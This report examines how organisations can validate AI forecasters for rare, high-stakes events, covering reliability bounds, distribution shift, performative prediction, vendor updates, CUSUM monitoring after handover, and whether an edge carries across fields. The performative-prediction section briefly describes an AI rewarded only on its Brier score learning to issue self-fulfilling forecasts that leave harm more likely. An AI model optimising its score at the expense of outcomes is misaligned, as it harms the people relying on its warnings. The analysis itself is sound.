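Software engineers faced this problem well before self-driving cars. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The standard isn't excessive, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

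Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours and a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer can give it a 50% chance of surviving another billion hours only after it has run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

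Critics can dispute the assumption of complete ignorance, because a different starting belief changes the answer. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the gap between the goal and the available testing is too large for such details to matter. In one of their examples, the goal is even odds of surviving a million hours, but there is time for only 1,000 hours of testing. To conclude that the system meets this goal, an observer must already nearly believe it before the test begins. Nearly all the confidence therefore comes from outside the test and needs its own justification.

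Engineers can sometimes argue that a bridge will survive a rare extreme load because they built it to carry much more than the expected load. That argument rarely works for software, which fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under a measurable excess of stress. An AI forecaster is software too, so good forecasts in a hundred ordinary situations don't guarantee a sensible one in an unusual situation that looks similar.

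Some software is very reliable. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by using many copies for years, and nobody has that kind of evidence when deciding whether to adopt a new system.

The RAND report's argument has the same structure. Strigini defended the report's conclusion in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, and stated its assumption that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's totals combine many software releases, so they don't strictly meet that condition.

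### Substitutes for direct evidence

Disasters happen too rarely to provide enough cases, so organisations look for evidence that accumulates faster. Each substitute depends on an assumption that the available data usually can't confirm.

Near misses are useful if the share of them that turn into accidents is known, or is the same for the AI as for people. Suppose an AI that controls a plant halves the number of near misses but doubles the chance that each one becomes an accident. The accident rate would stay the same, but the near-miss record would look much better. Measuring that chance requires accident data, which the organisation lacks.

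Less serious crashes are a similar substitute, and we can check how well they work with Waymo's data. If the 82% reduction in injury crashes had applied equally to serious ones, there would have been about ten serious crashes. There were three, so the substitute correctly indicated a reduction but understated it. That is encouraging, though deaths may not follow the same pattern. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% at intersections and only 48% in rear-end crashes, so the result for deaths depends on which types of crash kill people.

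**Precursor events** are earlier steps towards a disaster, such as troops moving towards a capital before a coup. An organisation can score forecasts of troop movements much sooner than forecasts of coups. Relying on these scores assumes that disasters come by the expected route and that skill at forecasting the early steps extends to forecasting the disaster itself.

Breaking the forecast into steps doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. Suppose there is a 5% chance of troop movements and a 2% chance that a coup follows them, so the overall risk is 0.1%. By the Brier formula, checking whether the last step is 2% or 0.2% takes about 1,500 cases with troop movements. Since only one case in 20 has them, the organisation needs about 30,000 cases, as many as it would need to tell 0.1% from 0.01% directly. Testing an AI on precursors can still reveal a bad forecaster early, because an AI that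 can't foresee troop movements is unlikely to foresee a coup.

**Pooling similar risks** increases the number of trials. Earthquake researchers do this by dividing a region into small squares and averaging the scores over all of them. Pooling requires the forecaster to be about equally good at every risk in the pool, and the risks to be largely independent. Suppose an AI makes 30,000 forecasts about rare events of many kinds and none of the events happens. The upper bound on the average rate is then 1 in 10,000. But if only 300 of the forecasts concerned coups, the upper bound for coups alone is still 1%.

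Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of how similar two products are. They also show that a short run of successes proves little even if the products are similar enough. If a method has produced n adequate systems in n attempts, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next system is adequate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%, which is far too low when a failure would be a disaster.

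**Simulations** can contain as many disasters as their designers want, but they have to reproduce the situations in which the AI would really fail, in roughly the right proportions. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated Waymo's system in the drivers' place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the system handles human mistakes, but the test included no crashes that only a self-driving car would cause, because the researchers started from human ones. Failure in a realistic simulation is a stronger reason to reject a system than success is to accept one.

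Agreement among forecasters is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three forecasters each fail to warn of 10% of disasters. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one disaster in 1,000. But if one disaster in 20 is so unusual that everyone misses it, all three will miss about 5%, even though each still misses only 10%. Littlewood and Strigini report that separate teams' versions of the same program fail together like this, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. AI forecasters trained on similar data may do the same. Disagreement between them is often more informative, because the organisation can use it to decide where to look more closely.

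### When the human record is no better

The analysts' estimate of 1 in 10,000 is equally untested. A person who answered 100 questions a year, all about events with a 1% chance, would need 30 years to reach the 3,000 questions in the earlier example. Superforecasters earned their reputation on much shorter records. Driving is unusual in having a solid human baseline, because Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year.

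Some institutions have long records under human control. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the rule of three, 81 years without an event are still consistent with an annual risk of up to 3.7%, even if the years are independent and the risk has stayed constant. The record is some evidence in favor of human control, and an AI would start without one, but it reflects how well a whole system of people, procedures and deterrence has worked. It is weak evidence of whether any analyst in that system can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

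Analysts haven't proved accurate about disasters, so an organisation can't defend them on that ground. Their lack of proof doesn't count in favour of the AI either. Good scores on ordinary questions would justify handing ordinary forecasts to the AI, but forecasts of rare events need a separate decision based on other grounds, such as whether someone can reverse a mistake in time.

The organisation may not have to choose between the AI and its human forecasters. If it would evacuate at a risk of 0.05%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% both lead it to evacuate, so it doesn't matter which is more accurate. When the forecasts would lead to different actions, it can keep using both and evacuate if either is above the threshold. If each forecaster misses 30% of coups and their misses are independent, together they miss 9%, but if they always miss the same coups, the second forecaster adds only false alarms.

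## Changes in the world and in the AI after testing

Even a fair test on enough questions shows only how well the AI forecast at the time. The organisation will use its forecasts later, when the AI, the questions and the world may have changed. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a medical statistics paper, argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one.

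### How a record goes out of date

The mix of questions can change after testing. Suppose most of the organisation's test questions concerned interest rates, but after a war breaks out, half its new questions concern front lines. If the AI is still as good on each type, the organisation can reweight the old results to match the new mix, provided the test included enough questions about wars. Statisticians call any such change in the data a distribution shift. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) cites an algorithm for identifying emergency patients likely to need admission, which lost accuracy when COVID-19 changed patients' breathing rates and how they arrived at the hospital.

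The relation between evidence and outcome can also change. Suppose a central bank used to cut rates 90% of the time after using a certain phrase in a speech, but does so only 60% of the time under a new governor. An AI that still forecasts 90% adds 0.09 to its expected Brier score, while analysts who have moved to 70% add only 0.01. Reweighting the old questions can't fix this, because none of them reflect the new governor's habits.

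The vendor may update or replace the AI. If the new version puts the chance of a minister resigning at 5% where the old one put it at 15%, the old test scores are for a system the organisation no longer uses.

Finally, people may act on a forecast and so change the outcome, which researchers call performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it.

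### When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance of a strike, which would be right if nobody responded. Managers see the forecast and raise their pay offer, which cuts the chance to 30%. The AI's expected Brier score is then 0.46, worse than the 0.25 for analysts who had said 50%, even though the AI's warning was more useful. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a medical AI is, the faster its accuracy will appear to decline. A forecast that a supplier will fail, on the other hand, may scare off its customers and cause the failure.

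An AI could avoid the penalty by allowing for the reaction. Suppose the chance of a strike is 0.8 − 0.5p when the AI forecasts p. A forecast of 80% lowers the chance to 40% and so looks much too high, while a forecast of 53% lowers it to 53% and so is accurate. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces research on such forecasts to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon in the 1950s. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable, however people react to them, but adds that they are often undesirable. In the example, an AI rewarded only for its Brier score would learn to forecast about 53%, which leaves the chance of a strike 13 percentage points higher than a forecast of 80% would.

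The best statistical remedy, according to Feng and colleagues, is to withhold the AI's predictions in a random subset of cases, but this raises ethical problems in a hospital. An organisation could more easily seal a random tenth of its forecasts until the outcomes are known, at least where a missed warning would do little harm. Scoring only the cases in which nobody acted would give a biased sample, because people act on high forecasts and the remaining cases are mostly low ones. Acting on a forecast can't change the outcome of events the organisation has no influence over, such as most central bank decisions, so those forecasts don't have this problem.

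### New versions arrive before the evidence does

Metaculus would take more than four years to collect the roughly 1,300 shared questions needed to detect a gap as small as the 1.25 points it observed between its bots and Pros in spring 2026, but vendors replace their models within months. A version that lasts six months could be tested on about 150 of those questions. With that season's level of noise, 150 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 3.7 points, three times the observed gap.

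Pooling four years of results doesn't solve this, because the pool would mix very different systems, and its average wouldn't describe any system that people can still buy. The bot team's earlier rise of nearly 19 points was 15 times the gap in question.

An older version's record can still count for something. Suppose an update changes the AI's edge by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of τ. If the old version answered n questions and the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ, the old average estimates the new version's edge with variance σ²/n + τ². The old record is therefore worth as much as

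n / (1 + nτ²/σ²)

questions answered by the new version. However long the old record is, this never exceeds σ²/τ². With σ = 0.15, the discount works out as follows.

| Typical change in edge per update (τ) | What 1,000 old questions are worth | Most that any old record is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 474 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 184 | 225 |
| 0.02 | 53 | 56 |

If successive updates are independent, each adds another τ² to the variance. With τ = 0.01, the 1,000 old questions provide about as much evidence after two updates as 100 new ones would. The organisation has to estimate τ from the few earlier versions it has measured, so this adjustment is rough. If updates usually improve the AI, the old record will tend to understate the new version's performance, but the organisation also needs evidence that updates usually help.

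How much to discount evidence from before an update depends on the kind of update. Feng and colleagues rank updates to medical AI from recalibration, which only maps each old probability to a new one, up to training a new model from scratch. After a pure recalibration, the organisation can apply the mapping to all the old forecasts, rescore them and count them in full, as long as the vendor didn't use those outcomes to choose the mapping. A new underlying language model calls for a heavy discount.

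A better approach is to measure the change directly by running both versions on the same open questions. This needs no human forecasters, and it is precise because successive versions often give similar forecasts. Suppose the old version and the analysts answered the same 500 questions, and the differences between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. The old and new versions then answer 155 new questions, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding the two average differences estimates the new version's edge over the analysts with a standard error of 0.0078. Comparing the new version directly with the analysts would take about 370 questions to be as precise.

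The calculation assumes that the old version has the same edge over the analysts on the new questions as in the original test. The vendor also has to keep the old version running for a while, so the organisation should put this in the contract. Running the new version on the original 500 questions would be quicker, but its training data may contain the answers.

An update can also improve average accuracy while making some kinds of forecast worse. Leaving a model unchanged avoids bad updates, but it can become less accurate as the world changes. When Feng and colleagues wrote in 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration did not allow vendors to modify approved medical algorithms, but it had proposed that vendors set out in advance how they would make and check changes.

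### How fast language models age

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured how language models' accuracy changes over time, using a benchmark called Daily Oracle. Language models wrote the questions from each day's news articles, such as whether a House committee would vote unanimously for a bill that could ban TikTok. The study used 16,783 true/false questions and 14,727 multiple-choice questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions, where guessing gets about 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions.

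These older results come from models that vendors have since replaced several times. They also overstate how quickly forecasting skill fades, as the yearly true/false figures show.

| Model | Training data end | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2% | 79.9% | 78.1% | 74.4% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7% | 66.4% | 60.4% | 60.5% | 56.9% |
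| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 62.9% | 60.1% | 59.4% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

The questions from 2020 to 2023 tested Claude's memory, because its training data covered those years. Much of its drop in accuracy in 2024 comes from having to forecast instead of remember. Of the models with a known training cutoff, only GPT-3.5 had to forecast for more than one full calendar year. Its accuracy fell from 2022 to 2024 by 3.3 percentage points on true/false questions and 1.3 points on multiple-choice questions. Two other models often refused to answer, which lowered the overall average because Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong.

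Searching for news helps but may not fully solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues gave models up to five relevant articles, accuracy improved but still declined over time. Most models' accuracy declined even when they could read the article containing the answer, although it then reached about 90%. Dai and colleagues suspect that what the models had learned about the world was out of date. An organisation should therefore ask when a system's underlying model finished training, even if the system searches the web.

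Statistical models in medicine can also become less accurate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and was trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

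### The Epic sepsis model

A system can also perform worse than its record as soon as it is used in a new place. In 2018 the health software company Epic released a sepsis predictor that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

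In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a University of Michigan team tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of only 0.63. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

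The change in patients explains only part of the gap. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when doctors intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after doctors had acted. A forecasting vendor's record can mislead in the same way if its questions resolve by rules that don't match what the client needs to know.

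Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, using a new type of model that each hospital could tune on data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

| | Epic's own figures | Four health systems |
|---|---|---|
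| Version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Version 2 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Version 2 did better at every site and roughly matched Epic's figures, so the first version's poor results would have been a bad predictor of version 2's performance. However, all four health systems had tuned version 2 locally, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied widely between sites. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss many patients, and using Michigan's at Emory would give staff too many alarms.

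Performative effects complicate even this result, because an alert may prompt doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the alert look right. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, so a large distortion is less likely.

### Storms missing from the training data

Tests of this kind involve conditions that an AI has at least partly seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested an AI on conditions it had not seen. They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or stronger. As controls, they trained one version on the full data and another on a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms.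 They tested all three versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The controls forecast the storms' growth fairly well but somewhat underestimated it. The retrained model, which had no strong cyclones in its training data, failed to forecast that growth. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the controls' forecasts brought the central pressure below 970 hectopascals, the study's mark for Category 5 (lower pressure means a stronger storm). None of the retrained model's forecasts went below 980. When the retrained model started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

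Nothing in the output showed that these forecasts were wrong. The retrained model also matched the controls on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones, so all three would have scored about equally on a test with thousands of ordinary cases.

The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data. It could then forecast Category 5 storms there to some extent, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, since they develop by a different mechanism.

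A follow-up, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), examined the April 2024 downpour in Dubai, which brought nearly twice the highest rainfall in the local training data. Two of three AI models predicted most of the rain five days ahead. Similar storms had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker local ones. The researchers didn't retrain the models without the similar storms because it would have cost too much, so the evidence about how the models succeeded is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

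The experiment doesn't show that AI is generally bad at forecasting cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that a newer system, FGN, located about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately than a leading physics-based model, though it still underestimated peak winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, trained partly on a dedicated cyclone database, that also beats specialised models at forecasting intensity. Both systems' training data included strong storms. Unusual storm behaviour can still lead to errors. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

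Language models learn differently from weather models, so the comparison with forecasts of politics or markets is only an analogy, but it suggests checking whether similar events have arisen in a similar way anywhere before. A country's first coup, for example, has many precedents elsewhere that an AI may have learned from. If an event has no such precedent, a good average score gives no reason to expect either a good forecast or a bad one.

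### Monitoring after a handover

The organisation needs to keep scoring the AI against its analysts after the handover. The simplest method is a rolling average of the latest paired differences, but it is noisy. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.015. If the AI's true edge is still 0.01, the average will be below zero about a quarter of the time. If the organisation waits for an average below −0.02 before responding, any one check has only a one in four chance of detecting that the edge has fallen to −0.01.

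Control charts, long used in factories to detect faulty production, make better use of the data. One type, the CUSUM chart, adds up small losses until the total is convincing. Suppose an edge of 0.01 is normal and −0.01 is unacceptable. The running total starts at zero. Each time a question resolves, someone subtracts the paired difference from the total, so a loss for the AI raises it. If the total becomes negative, they reset it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 3.0. By a standard approximation, an AI with its normal edge causes a false alarm about once every 1,500 questions, or once in five years at 25 questions a month.

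An AI whose edge has dropped to −0.01 triggers the alarm after about 215 questions on average. If each question takes three months to resolve, the alarm comes nearly a year after the decline began. The table gives average delays for other losses of accuracy. The chart is adjusted to each loss, and the rate of false alarms per question stays the same.

| Fall in the AI's edge | Questions until the alarm | Delay at 25 questions a month | Delay at 10 a month |
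|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 440 | 21 months | 47 months |
| 0.02 | 215 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 0.04 | 87 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 0.10 | 22 | 4 months | 5 months |

As worked out earlier, a Brier shortfall of 0.01 costs an average of $500 per decision. If an AI became that much worse than the analysts, an organisation making 200 decisions a year would lose nearly $100,000 before the chart showed the problem. Correlated questions lengthen the delay. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, most versions will be gone before the chart can show a modest decline, so the side-by-side test at each update matters more than the chart.

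The chart also depends on people continuing to forecast. Without their forecasts, the organisation would see only the AI's own Brier score, which rises and falls with the difficulty of the questions. The analysts should answer a random sample of questions without seeing the AI's forecasts, and often enough to stay in practice. A smaller sample saves money but slows detection. If they answer only a quarter of the 25 monthly questions, the average time to detect a fall of 0.02 grows from 12 months to just over three years.

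Alarms on inputs are faster because the organisation doesn't have to wait for outcomes. It can track the mix of topics, the time horizons, how often the AI's searches find nothing, and which model version produced each forecast. It can also track how far the AI's forecasts are from the analysts'. Suppose that distance has averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If it rises to 0.15, the change will be five standard errors after 50 questions, or two months. The organisation will then know that something has changed, but not whether the AI or the analysts got worse.

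Input alarms can also miss real problems or react to harmless changes. If the central bank's phrase loses its meaning, the speeches may look the same as before. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of hospital data, detected no shift after an upgrade to a more sensitive heart test, but it did detect one after changes in how often a hospital ordered two other tests.

As a compromise when outcomes are slow, Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring a related outcome that arrives sooner, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. An organisation that relies on six-month forecasts could similarly monitor the AI's one-month forecasts. These short-term results would be weak grounds for handing decisions to the AI, but they are good enough for an early warning, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation.

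*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that ordinary control charts assume the forecasts don't affect the outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a monitor can sometimes ignore people's reactions to the forecasts, for example if the bias from those reactions stays constant. Constant bias is hard to assume just after a handover, when people are still learning how much to trust the AI, so the sealed forecasts are most valuable then.

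When an alarm goes off, the organisation should first check for incorrectly resolved questions and unannounced updates to the AI, then compare results by topic to see whether the mix of questions has changed. If the AI has become worse on one topic, the analysts can resume making those forecasts while the investigation continues. Someone other than the vendor should run the monitoring because, as Feng and colleagues note, a vendor that monitors its own product has a conflict of interest.

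## Whether success in one field carries over to another

Suppose an organisation's AI has answered 500 questions in each of five fields (interest rates, elections, oil prices, epidemics and court rulings) and has outscored the analysts by 0.02 on average. The organisation now wants to use it to forecast which suppliers will fail, a field in which it has not been tested. For a claim about this sixth field, the sample size is five, the number of fields tested, even though 2,500 questions have been resolved. Another 10,000 questions about interest rates would show more precisely how well the AI forecasts interest rates but almost nothing about how well it forecasts supplier failures.

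### A model with two levels

A hierarchical model treats the fields as a sample, much as an ordinary test treats questions as a sample. Each field has its own true edge, and these edges vary around a mean μ with standard deviation ω. Within a field, the paired differences vary around that field's edge with standard deviation σ.

Suppose the edges follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02. An edge of zero is then one standard deviation below the mean, so the AI is worse than people in about 16% of new fields, and worse by more than 0.01 in about 7%. These percentages come from real differences between fields, so they would remain even if the organisation had enough questions to know the edge in every tested field exactly.

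The number of questions does affect how well the organisation can estimate the mean edge. With k fields and n questions in each, the variance of the overall average is

ω²/k + σ²/(kn).

The table uses ω = 0.02 and σ = 0.15.

| Fields | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error of the mean edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.009 |
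| 20 | 125 | 2,500 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.004 |

With five fields, increasing the number of questions from 2,500 to 50,000 barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 2,500 over 20 fields cuts it by more than 40%. Someone who treated all 2,500 questions as independent would report a standard error of 0.003, a third of the true figure for five fields.

### What five or six fields can show

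Calculating the 16% requires knowing how much the edge varies between fields, and a handful of fields gives only a rough estimate of that. Suppose the organisation has measured the edge in each tested field exactly, and these edges have a standard deviation of 0.02. In the last column, the mean edge is fixed at 0.02.

| Fields tested | 95% interval for the true spread | Share of fields where the AI is worse |
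|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 to 0.057 | 5% to 36% |
| 6 | 0.012 to 0.049 | 5% to 34% |
| 20 | 0.015 to 0.029 | 9% to 25% |
| 50 | 0.017 to 0.025 | 12% to 21% |

The mean is also uncertain. Allowing for both uncertainties, the results from five fields give a 95% range of −0.04 to +0.08 for the AI's edge over human judgment in a sixth field, and a 21% chance that the AI is worse there.

Beating people in all five fields tested is weak evidence that an AI will beat them in another. An AI that is worse than people in 16% of fields would still have a 42% chance of winning in all five. At the usual 95% confidence level, five wins out of five are compatible with an AI that loses in up to 45% of fields. Lowering that limit to 16% would take wins in 18 fields without a loss.

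Noise in each field's results can also make the fields look more different than they are. With 100 questions per field, each observed lead has a standard error of 0.015. Even if the AI's true lead were 0.02 in all five fields, it would have a 38% chance of appearing to trail in at least one. The organisation should therefore subtract the variance due to noise from the variance of the observed leads when estimating how much the true leads differ. With only five fields, the result is sometimes zero or negative even when the fields do differ.

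The model also assumes that the new field is like a random draw from the same collection as the old ones. Testers usually choose fields with public data and quick outcomes. Whether a supplier fails may depend on private accounts and a conversation with its bank, so the five tested fields may be a poor guide even to the average across fields. The organisation cannot enlarge the sample by splitting interest rates into the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England. That would raise the count from five fields to seven, but the three central banks resemble each other far more than any of them resembles a supplier.

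### Formulas against expert judgment

The broadest evidence on whether a method of prediction works across fields predates today's AI. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions of human behaviour with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas nearly always did as well or better. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies comparing experts with formulas in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64.

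*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas had a modest advantage over experts, about 10% on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and experts in 6% to 16%.

If each study counts as a field, these results resemble the example above. A bell curve fitted to the counts of 64, 64 and eight implies that the experts did better, if only slightly, in about 23% of studies. Some of the curve's spread comes from sampling error in the studies, so the true share is probably lower.

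Grove and Meehl found no pattern by subject or type of expert in the eight exceptions, where the experts did better than the formula. Their best explanation was a mixture of chance and the experts having more information. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema and is right in most weeks, but an observer who knows that he has just broken his leg will do better. More information isn't always an advantage, though, as Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews.

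These 136 studies are a good reason to expect that a statistical method will match experts in a new field. They are a weaker reason to trust an AI tested in a different field, because researchers usually built each formula from outcomes in the field where they used it. A formula for predicting parole violations cannot predict exam results. Researchers carried over the practice of fitting a formula to local data, not the formula itself. The studies also concerned human health and behaviour, so they cover far fewer than 136 independent fields.

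### AI forecasts by topic

Estimating how much an AI's edge over people varies by field requires scores for both on the same questions in many fields. Most published breakdowns give only the AI's scores, which also depend on how hard each topic is. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 language models, all now superseded, on 464 Metaculus questions from 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, had Brier scores (lower is better) from 0.092 on health and biology to 0.189 on the environment and energy. Eleven of the 12 models did better on politics than on economics. Lu suggests that models are weaker with numbers, and that splitting one statistic into several yes/no questions may have hurt them. Experts were better overall, but the study gives topic scores only for the models, so the models could still have done better relative to experts in economics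 than in politics.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* has no human baseline either, but two models' scores on the same questions show that a lead can vary by topic. Claude Opus 4.1 beat the newer Opus 4.6 by 0.009 overall on events that happened after their training data ended.

| Topic | Questions | Opus 4.1's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 745 | 0.004 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.003 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.001 |
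| Weather | 115 | 0.006 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.011 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.040 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.127 |
| Entertainment | 14 | 0.010 |
| Finance | 14 | 0.117 |

Politics, geopolitics and finance made up 7% of the questions but accounted for about 60% of the lead. The lead was at most 0.011 in each of the five largest topics. The large leads may be partly luck, since they come from topics with few questions. But if they are real, someone who had tested only the five largest topics would have badly underestimated the lead in the other three.

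Comparisons with people mostly divide questions by type instead of topic. In Metaculus' spring 2026 contest, the bots led the Pros on numeric questions but not on the other types. If the noise per question was about the same for each type, differences this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the bots' true edge were the same for every type. ForecastBench's contrast between dataset and market questions is better supported, because it appears across many AI systems. But it covers only two kinds of question, far too few to estimate how much results vary across kinds.

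### Diagnosis

Medicine has more direct comparisons, although diagnosis isn't forecasting and these studies count correct answers instead of scoring probabilities. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses simulated cases step by step. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

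EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO identified the diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians.

The AI's lead over physicians fell from 47 percentage points on hard cases to 33 on ordinary ones. The physicians' better performance accounted for 11 of those 14 points, and the AI's accuracy hardly changed. A hospital that already diagnoses 90% of its patients correctly could gain at most ten points from any AI, however large the AI's lead on hard cases. Physicians' accuracy also depends on their working conditions. Without their references, they solved only 22% of the hard cases, which would have made the AI's lead 61 points instead of 47.

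Other tests of AI on emergency cases found smaller leads.

- Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians.
- *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases* used records of 154 real patients at a Chinese hospital. Three models scored 86% to 90%, against 77.5% for junior emergency physicians.

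The AI outperformed the doctors in every study, by 9 to 47 points. With a range that wide, the lead in any one study is a poor estimate of the lead at another hospital. The range doesn't measure how much a single system's lead varies, because the studies used different systems, doctors and cases. For a claim about supplier failures, all of the studies together count as evidence from roughly one field.

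Even within diagnosis, success at one task may not extend to another. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions a doctor should consider. An AI may still beat people at a task it does poorly, however. In the Chinese study, all five models produced more complete lists than the junior physicians did. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, pointed out that the OpenAI model had offered second opinions and had not managed patients in real time. MAI-DxO hasn't treated real patients either. Microsoft's published comparison didn't include teams of specialists, and the company plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with those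 of physicians.

### Whether a threshold can transfer

An organisation with several fields to assess may want a single rule, such as using the AI wherever its Brier edge is at least 0.02. No published study appears to have tested whether such a rule works across fields, and the arithmetic suggests that it would not. In each of the three invented fields below, the AI has an edge of exactly 0.02.

| | Rate decisions | Regulators' rulings | Supplier failures |
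|---|---|---|---|
| Share of events that happen | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| Brier score of always giving the base rate | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.038 |
| Analysts' Brier score | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.030 |
| AI's Brier score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Raw edge | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reduction in the analysts' score | 10% | 17% | 67% |
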